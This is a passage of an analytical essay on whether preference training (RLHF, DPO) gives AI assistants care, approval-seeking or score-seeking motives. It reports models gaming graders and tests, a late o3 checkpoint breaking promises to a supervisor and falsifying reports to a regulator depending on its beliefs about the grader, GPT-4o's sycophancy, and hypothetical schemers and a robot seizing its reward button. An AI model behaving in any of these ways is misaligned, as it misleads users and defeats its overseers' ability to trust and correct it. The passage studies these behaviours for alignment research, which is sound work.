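Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution but skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round, so that any model π implies a set of scores: r(x, y) = β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x), which is very expensive to calculate, cancels out. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the assistant itself:

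Loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Training on this loss makes chosen replies more likely relative to rejected ones. The changes are biggest where the model's implied scores rank the rejected reply above the chosen one. For the 100 raters and a β of 0.5, the loss is lowest when the candid reply has a probability of 0.58, the same as before.

This is also a problem for the survey that calls RLHF "internalized" motivation and DPO "extrinsic", because if both methods have the same ideal result, using a reward model can't be what makes an assistant's motivation internal. The methods do differ in practice. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored its summaries above the reference ones 62.2% of the time after reinforcement learning and 45.9% after DPO. But this is a difference in how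 well the training worked, and it isn't evidence about whose motivation the model has.

### When a rare reply takes over

The garbled reply stays rare only while β is large enough and the reference model stays fixed. In long training runs, developers sometimes replace the reference with a recent version of the model being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did this because the penalty had come to dominate and the model was changing less and less. After each replacement, the penalty restarts from zero, and training can multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Ackermann and colleagues show that i rounds have the same ideal result as one round with β divided by i.

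Repeated rounds have a dramatic effect on the business plan example:

| Rounds at β = 0.5 | Equivalent β | Candid | Flattering | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | 80% | 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 0.5 | 58% | 42% | 3 in 100 million |
| 5 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2% | 3 in a billion | 98% |

The training appears to work for the first few rounds, as the assistant becomes almost perfectly candid. But in the ninth round, the garbled reply overtakes the candid one.

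These figures assume ideal training. A real run can't reward a reply that the model never produces, and at 3 in 100 million the model would have to write about 35 million replies to produce one garbled page. Training could still raise the garbled page's probability indirectly, because the same weights produce many different replies. Rewarding slightly garbled replies may make worse ones more likely.

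Something similar happens in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while performance on separate test questions falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It attributes this to a penalty too weak to stop the model from exploiting the reward. It also warns that replacing the reference model lets the trained model drift further from the original, and recommends instead keeping the reference fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier.

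According to Lambert's textbook, most RLHF still used the penalty as of 2026, but Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks where a rule checks the answer. Ackermann's group tested dropping it with a more fallible grader, a small language model that scored solutions to school mathematics problems and could see the correct answers. One model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training, 55.5% after training with the penalty, and only 1.9% after training without it. In runs without the penalty, a smaller model learned to fill its answers with brackets and made-up formatting tags that fooled the grader.

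A penalty doesn't guarantee safety either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge detected similar reward hacking at every setting. Such weights may be too small because, under the formula, each extra point of reward can multiply a reply's odds by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

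Still, moving far from the starting model isn't always harmful. In the summarising task, periodically replacing the reference model raised the small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this happened because training settled in regions where small changes to the model matter less and the reward model is more accurate.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty, because the model learns from replies it already gives. Lambert's textbook describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many ways of doing well on a new task, this kind of training tends to reach ones near the original model. Training on a fixed set of written answers can move a model much further, since it may hardly ever have given those answers itself. So the limit on rare replies comes partly from the penalty and partly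 from training on the model's own replies.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The assistant normally doesn't receive its score. The training software uses the score to calculate changes to the weights, and the developer usually stops running the reward model once the assistant is released. When a user then asks about a business plan, the adjusted weights produce a reply that isn't scored.

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several replies and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, but the language model doesn't see the scores. An agent that writes software, however, may see test results that closely track its reward. Reward-seeking, in which a model acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, doesn't require a visible score, because the model can guess what would score well.

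In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that we should not assume trained agents will want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He expects that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such agents, because reward is a mechanism that changes an agent and, in his words, "chisels cognitive grooves" in it.

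Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that have just run, which are the ones for recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but its training has given it no reason to press the button, because no button-seeking thought has ever led to reward. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot care about buttons instead.

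Turner argues that selecting agents for getting reward doesn't have to produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes but most people don't make that their goal. Selecting agents for getting reward also selects them for getting whatever reliably accompanies it. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours wanting the red object as much as wanting the reward.

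This seems right about what follows from selection alone. In the business plan example, a higher score for candour doesn't determine what the assistant learns to pursue. The candid reply scores 0.85 whether the assistant reached it by checking the plan's figures or by working out what a rater would like, and training strengthens whichever method it used.

Turner limits the argument to methods that, like the training step above, directly strengthen behaviour that earned reward. Other methods do optimise for reward. Value iteration, for example, calculates how much future reward each situation can lead to and chooses actions accordingly. Turner accepts that it would make an agent cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, but he doubts that its assumptions, such as trying every action, hold for real agents. A more practical example is a game-playing program that searches for the move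 with the highest predicted chance of winning, which is very close to its reward.

A more serious reply is that the simple methods can themselves produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left lever gives a reward. If the network has no memory, it learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left after the reward moves to the right lever unless further training changes its weights. The same training method can have a different result if the network has a memory, sees the result of each pull, and trains in a world where the reward sometimes moves. That network can learn to switch levers after a few failures, with no further change to its weights.

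That is a good objection to any claim that the training method settles the question. But the second network can do this because it receives its rewards as input, which an ordinary chat assistant doesn't. The objection is stronger for agents that receive test results as they work.

By December 2025, AI models were often cheating on tasks, for example by writing programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Many people took this "reward hacking" as evidence against Turner. He responded that the term covers two behaviors: exploiting a badly specified task, which people had mostly observed, and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, which he had argued against expecting.

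The distinction is fair, although a model that rigs a test is pursuing something closer to the score than to what the user wanted. Turner also gave up part of his earlier case. He had assumed that agents wouldn't know about reward early in training, so thoughts about it couldn't be strengthened then. But language models have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

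### What it could mean to inject human values

People sometimes say that RLHF injects human values into a model. They could mean that training copies a representation, giving the assistant something like the rater's own idea of why candour matters. They could also mean that training strengthens dispositions the model already had, or that it creates a new goal, which the assistant then pursues in situations unlike those in training.

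The mathematics best supports strengthening. The formula multiplies probabilities that the starting model already assigned, so a reply with a probability of zero would stay at zero. The starting model gave the candid reply 20% of the time, and the raters' choices only made it more frequent. The persona selection model is a similar idea on a larger scale, in which post-training mainly picks out a character that the model learned in pretraining.

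However, a model may have "already had" a behavior only in a technical sense. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so even the garbled reply had some chance of appearing from the start. When ten rounds of training raise that chance from one in a billion to 98%, it would be misleading to say that they merely strengthened an existing disposition.

The formula is not evidence that training copies human motivation into the model, since it would give the same result if the 0.85 had been generated at random. A model may contain representations that resemble people's ideas of honesty, but it could have learned those from text. Finding them would require looking inside the model.

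The formula doesn't show whether training gives the model a new goal. It treats each prompt separately and describes only how often each reply occurs, whereas a goal would show up in how the model behaves on prompts it never trained on. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its behaviour on others. Lambert's textbook reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to follow a route through city streets using directions such as north and east, and was then tested with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on example answers cut it to 1.3%. So reward can teach something more general than the rewarded answers, but a model could have this navigation skill without having a goal of its own.

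The feedback objection may only require that feedback strengthened evaluative motivation, because such motivation still counts if it existed in a weaker form beforehand. But then "borrowed from the raters" describes only the change in the assistant's behaviour, and much of the behaviour that changed came from the text the model had trained on.

### An attempt to induce chosen values

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried to train particular values into models, including curiosity, honesty, empathy and deception. They combined four existing preference datasets and had a language model list the values each reply expressed. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs of replies in which only one expressed it, and trained models with DPO to prefer that reply. The resulting training sets ranged from 66,509 pairs for empathy to 637 for violence.

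If the original judge, a person or another AI, had preferred the reply without the chosen value, the researchers reversed the choice. They did this in 53% of the empathy pairs. The study therefore tests whether training can instil a chosen value, not how raters' own preferences change a model.

Arora and colleagues trained eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, then asked each for 6,360 pieces of writing on political topics. They compared the original model with one that received an instruction to express the value, one that had the training, and one that had both. The table shows how often the intended value appeared, averaged over all 15, for the three base models and the fully post-trained versions of the same families:

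| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo 2 base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Mistral base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 post-trained | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 post-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral post-trained | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

Training on preferences made the models express the values more often, but in the post-trained models a simple instruction had a much larger effect. Those models could already write honestly or empathetically when asked, and the training only slightly increased how often they did so unasked. That looks more like strengthening an existing disposition than creating a goal. The instruction had no effect on the base models until they had been trained on preferences. This training may have taught them to follow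 instructions as well as to express the value.

Training generally had a larger effect when the penalty was weaker, as the formula predicts. With both training and instruction, fairness appeared in 39% of replies at a β of 0.9 and in 82% at 0.01. The amount of data mattered less than one might expect. Justice had 3,590 training pairs and appeared in about half of the replies at every β, while curiosity had 15,758 pairs and never exceeded 25%.

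Byrnes's necessity claim is about curiosity, but this experiment is poor evidence that training can supply that motive. Arora and colleagues define a value as a trait that a model's text can express, and their example of curiosity is asking follow-up questions. In Soares's terms, this is the behaviour without any evidence of the drive. The behaviour itself was also hard to identify. When people checked replies that the labelling model had marked as curious, at least one of three annotators agreed in only 54% of cases, and they often confused curiosity with engagement. The same method labelled the training data and measured the results, so its mistakes could affect both.

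The training affected more than the intended value. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. On 500 harmful requests, models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than before, while those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more. These comparisons used models that had both the training and the instruction, so they don't show how much the training alone contributed.

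Training for each of the 15 values also made models more likely to express empathy and validate the user. Models trained for empathy more often claimed to be sentient or to have emotions, and those trained for humour sometimes claimed to have a body. But training for any of the values made models claim to have desires less often, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the high rate in the original models. Training can therefore change what a model says about its own wants even when no one is training it to want anything different.

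## Whether the trained model pursues human values, approval or a high score

Suppose the training has worked, and the assistant now tells people when their business plan would lose money on every sale. The raters preferred that behaviour, but it doesn't reveal what, if anything, the assistant is after. At least four states could produce it:

- Care: the assistant wants what the raters' choices were meant to secure. Here, that is sound advice for the user, who might otherwise lose their savings.
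- Approval: it wants people to think well of it or its answers.
- Score: it wants a high mark from the grader, which may be a person, a reward model or a program.
- Habit: it has learned to point out losses in business plans and has no further aim in doing so.

People who say an assistant borrowed its motivation from humans seem to be thinking of care, but the candid reply earns the same score in all four cases.

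*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar point about trained AI systems in general. Some might want reward or something close to it. Others, which the essay calls schemers, might seek reward only to gain influence for another purpose. Still others might be "kludges", bundles of many motives that together happen to score well. All three kinds can do about equally well in training. A schemer would act like a model that wants a high score for as long as the grader had power over it. Real assistants may well be kludges that act from habit in everyday chat and from something closer to score-seeking in tasks that resemble their training.

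### What the assistant does when nobody is grading

A model that pursues human values, one that pursues approval and one that pursues a high score would behave differently once the grader is absent or mistaken. For example, the assistant might learn that its grader now gives top marks for praising every plan, while the user hopes to hear that the plan is good.

| State | Nobody is grading | The grader wrongly rewards praise |
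|---|---|---|
| Care | Points out the loss | Points out the loss |
| Approval | Praises the plan, to please the user | Praises the plan, to please the user |
| Score | No clear prediction | Praises the plan, to please the grader |
| Habit | Points out the loss, if the plan resembles those in training | Same |

These predictions hold only while the weights stay fixed. If developers kept training the assistant with the mistaken scores, it could drift towards seeking praise whichever state it started in.

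It is unclear how a model that pursues a high score would behave without a grader, because there would be no score to pursue. Redwood Research accepts that this is ambiguous, but thinks such a model might act as though it were still in training, since it couldn't rule that out. Developers might also keep training the model after release, in which case there would still be a grader.

How an approval-seeking assistant behaves depends on its audience, which after release is the user rather than the raters. If a user asked for brutal criticism of a plan, the assistant might exaggerate the plan's flaws instead of praising it.

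An assistant that cares about the user and one that has only the habit give the same answers in the table, so telling them apart takes an unfamiliar case. For example, the user might run a charity that sells mosquito nets below cost and covers the difference with donations. An assistant with only the habit might warn that the charity loses money on every net. One that cared about the user's interests would see that the loss is deliberate and check whether the donations are large enough.

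### A drive for approval that also works in private

People want approval too, but many of them behave well even when nobody is watching, so their behaviour is harder to predict than the table suggests. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) attributes this to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward.

Byrnes gives the example of a person talking to Zoe while the two are paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems to feel good, the person's brain produces a positive reward signal, and if she seems to feel bad, a negative one. So the person comes to want Zoe to like them and what they are doing. The drive then generalises, and merely imagining what Zoe would think also produces a signal. Someone who follows a rule in an empty room can therefore feel proud immediately. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of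 times a day in most people. He explains saving for a car the same way, since the saver feels proud now and doesn't have to wait three months for a benefit.

For this to work, the brain's reward function has to respond to thoughts as well as events. A person can then feel ashamed of a wish that nobody else will ever discover. Byrnes uses this to explain why people want to have some desires and not others. In a system without such a drive, a desire is useful mainly because it helps the system get what it wants.

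Approval Reward is a hypothesis, and Byrnes traces it to groups of brain cells whose role is also hypothetical. One commenter objects that if a drive can explain saving for a car, it can be stretched to explain almost anything, and asks what Approval Reward predicts that a rival theory wouldn't. That is a fair criticism, but the comparison with machines depends only on the weaker claim that people sometimes want to deserve approval even when they won't receive it. Another commenter points out that Adam Smith said something similar in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, that people want to be praiseworthy and not just to receive praise.

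### The robot and the reward button

Byrnes then asks what would happen if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever they noticed a robot following rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a deceptive and ruthless undercurrent, rather than the pride in following rules that we might expect. The presses have to be secret because a robot that could see the button would come to want the presses themselves, and might eventually seize the button.

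When no one is watching, the robot gains nothing by following a rule and loses nothing by breaking one. If it only appears to follow a rule, it still gets the reward. Being noticed therefore predicts reward better than following rules does, and learning favours the desire that better predicts reward. Byrnes adds that a sincere desire to follow rules wouldn't form even temporarily, and that further training would quickly remove it if it did.

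This argument assumes that the robot learns by reinforcement and plans ahead, with rewards creating its desires and desires guiding its plans. It also assumes that the robot's reward depends only on outward behaviour, as in nearly all published reinforcement learning. Byrnes says that programmers might one day write something like Approval Reward into an AI's reward function, but that nobody yet knows how.

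The robot must also have enough experience of following rules without being noticed, or of being rewarded when it hasn't followed them. If the person saw everything and never made a mistake, the two desires would predict reward equally well, and Turner's argument that training favours whatever reliably accompanies reward would apply to both. In RLHF, the reward model typically scores every reply that the assistant writes in training. Being candid and appearing candid to the grader therefore differ only when the grader makes a mistake, such as giving high marks to a confident calculation that contains a hidden error. Graders do make such mistakes, so the argument still has some force against RLHF, but less than in the robot's case.

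Byrnes himself does not extend the argument to language models. He thinks they get their abilities mainly from imitating people and therefore behave, to some extent, as if they had Approval Reward. He says he does not know whether that behaviour is robust or will break down in more powerful models.

In the strongest reply on this question, a commenter thinks that base models pick up approval-seeking from human text and that later training can preserve or lose it. The commenter describes RLHF as "basically pure Approval Reward training" and says that overdoing it can cause sycophancy. Byrnes appears to have more or less agreed. If the commenter is right, RLHF could give an assistant the human kind of approval motive, which works even in private, rather than the robot's.

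However, the comment treats two uses of approval as one. In RLHF, people's approval determines the reward, as it does when someone presses the robot's button, whereas in Approval Reward, the reward responds to the learner's own thoughts about approval. A reward model scores the text of a reply without access to what the assistant's network represented while writing it, so by Byrnes's definitions RLHF is closer to the button. The commenter could still be right that the starting model can already write like someone who takes pride in honest advice, and that the raters' choices make it do so more often. In that case, the approval motive came from imitating human characters, and the raters only selected it.

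Another commenter suggests that an intelligent agent might work out for itself that doing what its community would approve of is a good rule of thumb in an unpredictable world. Byrnes replies that he generally wears boots in the snow, but because he understands why, he sometimes leaves them off. An intelligent agent would likewise stop seeking approval whenever approval no longer served its goals. This seems right, and it means that an agent can behave for a long time as if it valued approval for its own sake while seeking it only as a means to other goals.

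### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to test whether a model pursues a high score is to change its beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, uses this test. The paper counts a model as reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, but not if it only has a habit that happens to score well.

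In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. The input also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, and they don't think such prompts can measure reward-seeking reliably, since a capable model may recognise the test. In another of their examples, a model said it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

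The researchers therefore put the beliefs into the model through training. A language model wrote thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, half of them about each party. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI had responded, so a copy couldn't imitate an AI that obeyed its grader.

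The documents in earlier tests covered only one party, which spoiled the tests because a model could assume that others wanted the same thing. Including a second party solved this problem. For example, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from one-party documents that EU law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Similarly, a model that knows only the grader's preference might follow it because it assumes that users share it.

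For any feature f of an answer, the measure is:

Grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

R is the share of valid answers that have the feature. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always followed the other party would have a gap of −100, and one that ignored both would have a gap of 0. When averaging across features, the researchers replaced each R with its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a feature that is already very common can't become much more common. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to about 92%.

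If we applied the method to the business plan, f could be praise, with users as the other party. A score-seeking assistant would have a large positive gap, because it would praise the plan in one copy and criticise it in the other. An assistant that wanted users' approval would have a large negative gap. An assistant that cared and one that acted from habit would both have a gap near zero, so the method can identify score-seeking but can't distinguish between these two.

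Højmark and colleagues mostly used trivial choices of programming style:

- building a list with a compact one-line expression, called a list comprehension, or with a loop
- using single or double quotation marks
- catching errors or letting the program fail

Researchers compared the grader with users of AI coding assistants and with OpenAI's leadership. As a control, they invented an EU law, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.

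### What happened during o3's training

The researchers tested four checkpoints of o3, which are versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairings of the parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

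On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the early one. For every pairing that included the grader, the estimated probability that the average gap had grown between the earliest and latest checkpoints was 1.000. The gaps in pairings without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if later checkpoints had only been better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some longer ones, and the researchers don't know why.

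They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
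|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late checkpoint acted honestly depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. An observer who saw only the copy with that belief might think the model cared about keeping promises. Before it had read any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time, so it may already have been acting as though finishing the task was what counted.

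In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Its beliefs about the grader again made little difference at the early checkpoint and a large difference at the late one.

These results suggest that the late checkpoint wasn't acting purely from habit, because a habit wouldn't change so much with beliefs about the grader. They also favour the score state over a desire for users' approval, since the late checkpoint tended to side with the grader when users wanted something else. The grader in the documents was an automated system that scored code, so the motive doesn't look like a human one passed on through ratings.

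But the study tested checkpoints from the middle of development, not ordinary RLHF assistants, and they had none of the safety training that might have changed what they pursued. The evidence for an increase also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

### Checking that the measure works

To check the method on models whose aims they already knew, the team trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. One learned to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. On list comprehensions, the grader-pleasing copy favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The user-pleasing copy was less convincing, because it leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-120b had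 favoured the grader before this training, and that this copy had learned its role least well.

They also tested models they hadn't trained themselves. Redwood Research had rewarded gpt-oss-120b for passing automatic tests of its code, and the model had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The cheating model's grader gap on list comprehensions, averaged over the three other parties, was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar cheating version of Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the increase suggests the models had learned something broader than that one trick.

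The unmodified models' results are more relevant to finished assistants than the o3 results, but they differ between models. The 33-point gap for gpt-oss-120b suggests some reward-seeking, while the 2-point gap for Kimi K2.5 is compatible with care or habit. This comparison is uncertain because all the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

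The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean only that the model hadn't come to believe the documents. And training on them may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Still, the method gives better evidence than a model's written reasoning, because it tests whether different beliefs lead to different behaviour.

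Some evidence from other models points the same way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, but Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

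Reward-seeking may be easier to find than to remove. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, warns that training against bad behaviour might change only a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that broke promises to get a high score could then start keeping them for the same reason.

### When users liked the wrong answers

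The o3 study set invented preferences against each other, but in April 2025 OpenAI ran into a real conflict between what users liked and what was good for them, after it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

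The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course that the thumbs signal overpowered the main rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to improve. OpenAI's account is more cautious, since it names several possible causes and doesn't say how much each contributed.

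Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

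Short-term feedback can mislead because even an honest and attentive user can't rate consequences that haven't happened yet. In the business plan example, someone who has just read that their idea is brilliant may well press thumbs-up. They might lose their savings a year later, but the rating will already be in the training data.

The episode is evidence that this version of GPT-4o didn't robustly care about its users, because a model that did wouldn't have encouraged them to act on harmful impulses. It doesn't settle which of the other states the model was in. OpenAI wrote that the model "aimed to please the user", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Both descriptions treat approval as the model's motive, but training could instead have made flattery a habit, or taught the model that agreeable answers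 score well.

### Measuring sycophancy before and after training

OpenAI's account gives no measure of how much more sycophantic the update was than the previous version. Arora and colleagues did compare models before and after training on a related trait, and found that training for any of their 15 values made models validate users more. But validation isn't always sycophantic, and a grieving user may need it.

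An older experiment had a clearer standard for what counted as better. As Lambert explains, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained language models to score well with the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but those from the large one rose and then fell. That fall measures the harm from trusting an imperfect grader too much, and it can happen without the language model wanting anything. A thumbs-up signal could produce more and more flattery in the same way.

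A more informative test of sycophancy would compare a model before and after preference training while varying what the user wants to hear. One user might hope for praise of a business plan, and another might ask for harsh criticism of the same plan. If training had only taught the model to flatter, it would praise the plan in both cases. If it tailored its verdict to each user, that would better fit a desire for approval, although a model with separate learned habits for different kinds of user could do the same.

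### Which state would be a borrowed valuation

The assistant should count as having taken on a human value only if it cares about what the raters' choices were meant to achieve. Suppose a parent who wants everyone to have enough to eat praises a child for sharing food. If the child comes to want everyone to have enough too, the parent has passed on a value. But if the child only wants more praise, the parent has created a different motive, since giving praise wasn't the parent's goal.

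An assistant that wants approval is like the second child. Its motive is about humans and resembles a human one, but the raters weren't expressing that motive when they chose the candid reply. A desire for a high score is even further from the raters' judgement, because the grader may be a program and the assistant would follow it even when it was wrong. A habit can preserve the raters' preferences very accurately, but having that habit isn't the same as valuing the user's interests.

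The feedback objection can be right that the assistant has evaluative motivation even if the assistant doesn't care about the user, because pursuing approval or a high score also involves evaluative motivation. But anyone who says the assistant borrowed its values from its raters has to show that it would still warn the user when the user wanted praise and the grader rewarded it.

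## How the objection differs from the claim about pretraining text

An assistant that passed this test would seem to care about its users, but that care need not have come from its raters. Its pretraining text includes many examples of people giving friends frank advice about money. According to the pretraining objection, a model can take on these people's motives by learning to predict what they write.

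The two objections are easy to confuse, because both trace an AI's motivation to people. They differ in most other respects:

| | Feedback objection | Pretraining objection |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the material | Raters, and the people who write their instructions | Millions of writers, few of whom had AI in mind |
| What they supply | Verdicts on a model's answers | Expressions of every human motive, in fact and fiction |
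| How the model learns it | Reward, or direct training on the verdicts | Predicting the next token |
| Which systems it covers | Models trained on human judgements | Base models and everything developers make from them |

Only the pretraining objection applies to a base model, since nobody has rated its answers. A simulated robot that starts from random weights and learns to walk from people's ratings of its movements has not been trained on any text, so only the feedback objection applies to it. Both objections apply to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

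The pretraining objection also covers more motives than the objection about human feedback. Ratings of answers may not teach curiosity or a wish to survive, but human writing is full of both. If a model acquires motives by learning to predict that writing, no language model can safely be cited as an example of a system without human drives.

### How prediction could carry motives over

Predicting a story well requires tracking what its characters want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda hopes that her ex-colleague David will recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, the model has to represent David's ambition and how it affects what he does.

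A model can represent a motive without having it, just as a biographer can explain Napoleon's ambition without wanting to invade Russia. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes tries to connect the two by describing pretraining as a way of turning observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. Brains have no such mechanism, since there is no simple translation between the sounds a listener predicts and the commands a speaker sends to the muscles of the mouth.

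Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model learns to continue both people's writing without wanting to imitate either. On this account, the model also learns human-like desires, habits and beliefs, which "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour it copies.

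Byrnes contrasts this with a learner that has no social instincts and doesn't imitate. When it sees Ahmed queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some.

He uses the same account to explain why current assistants seem nice. In human writing, nice behaviour is rarely the first step of a plot, so most of the niceness a model picks up persists when circumstances change. RLHF then removes much of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour. But raters can't tell sincere niceness from the kind that precedes a betrayal, so RLHF leaves the proportions of the two roughly as they were after pretraining. If that is right, raters can make an assistant candid more often, but whether any care lies behind the candour depends mostly on the pretraining text.

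Byrnes calls his diagram of this process oversimplified, and nobody has measured the proportions in it. He guesses that imitation accounts for 99% of a language model's competent behaviour, but this figure is about capabilities rather than motives. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that imitators aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't, and he limits the term "imitative learning" to pretraining. He accepts that a model may extend what it has learned in ways no human would, citing the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

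### The actress and the drunks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, and Nate Soares argue that learning to predict people doesn't make an AI model resemble them. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. Learning this wouldn't make her drunk. If it did, she might confuse one drunk with another and her predictions would get worse, so training that rewarded accuracy would keep her sober.

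People often predict an angry friend by letting themselves become a little angry. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this works because both people have the same kind of brain. A language model starts out with nothing in common with the people it has to predict, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find other methods. They also note that reasoning about a complicated event rarely involves simulating it in detail, and that when it does, the simulation doesn't usually take over the predictor. On their view, a kind reply comes from a mask over something that isn't very human.

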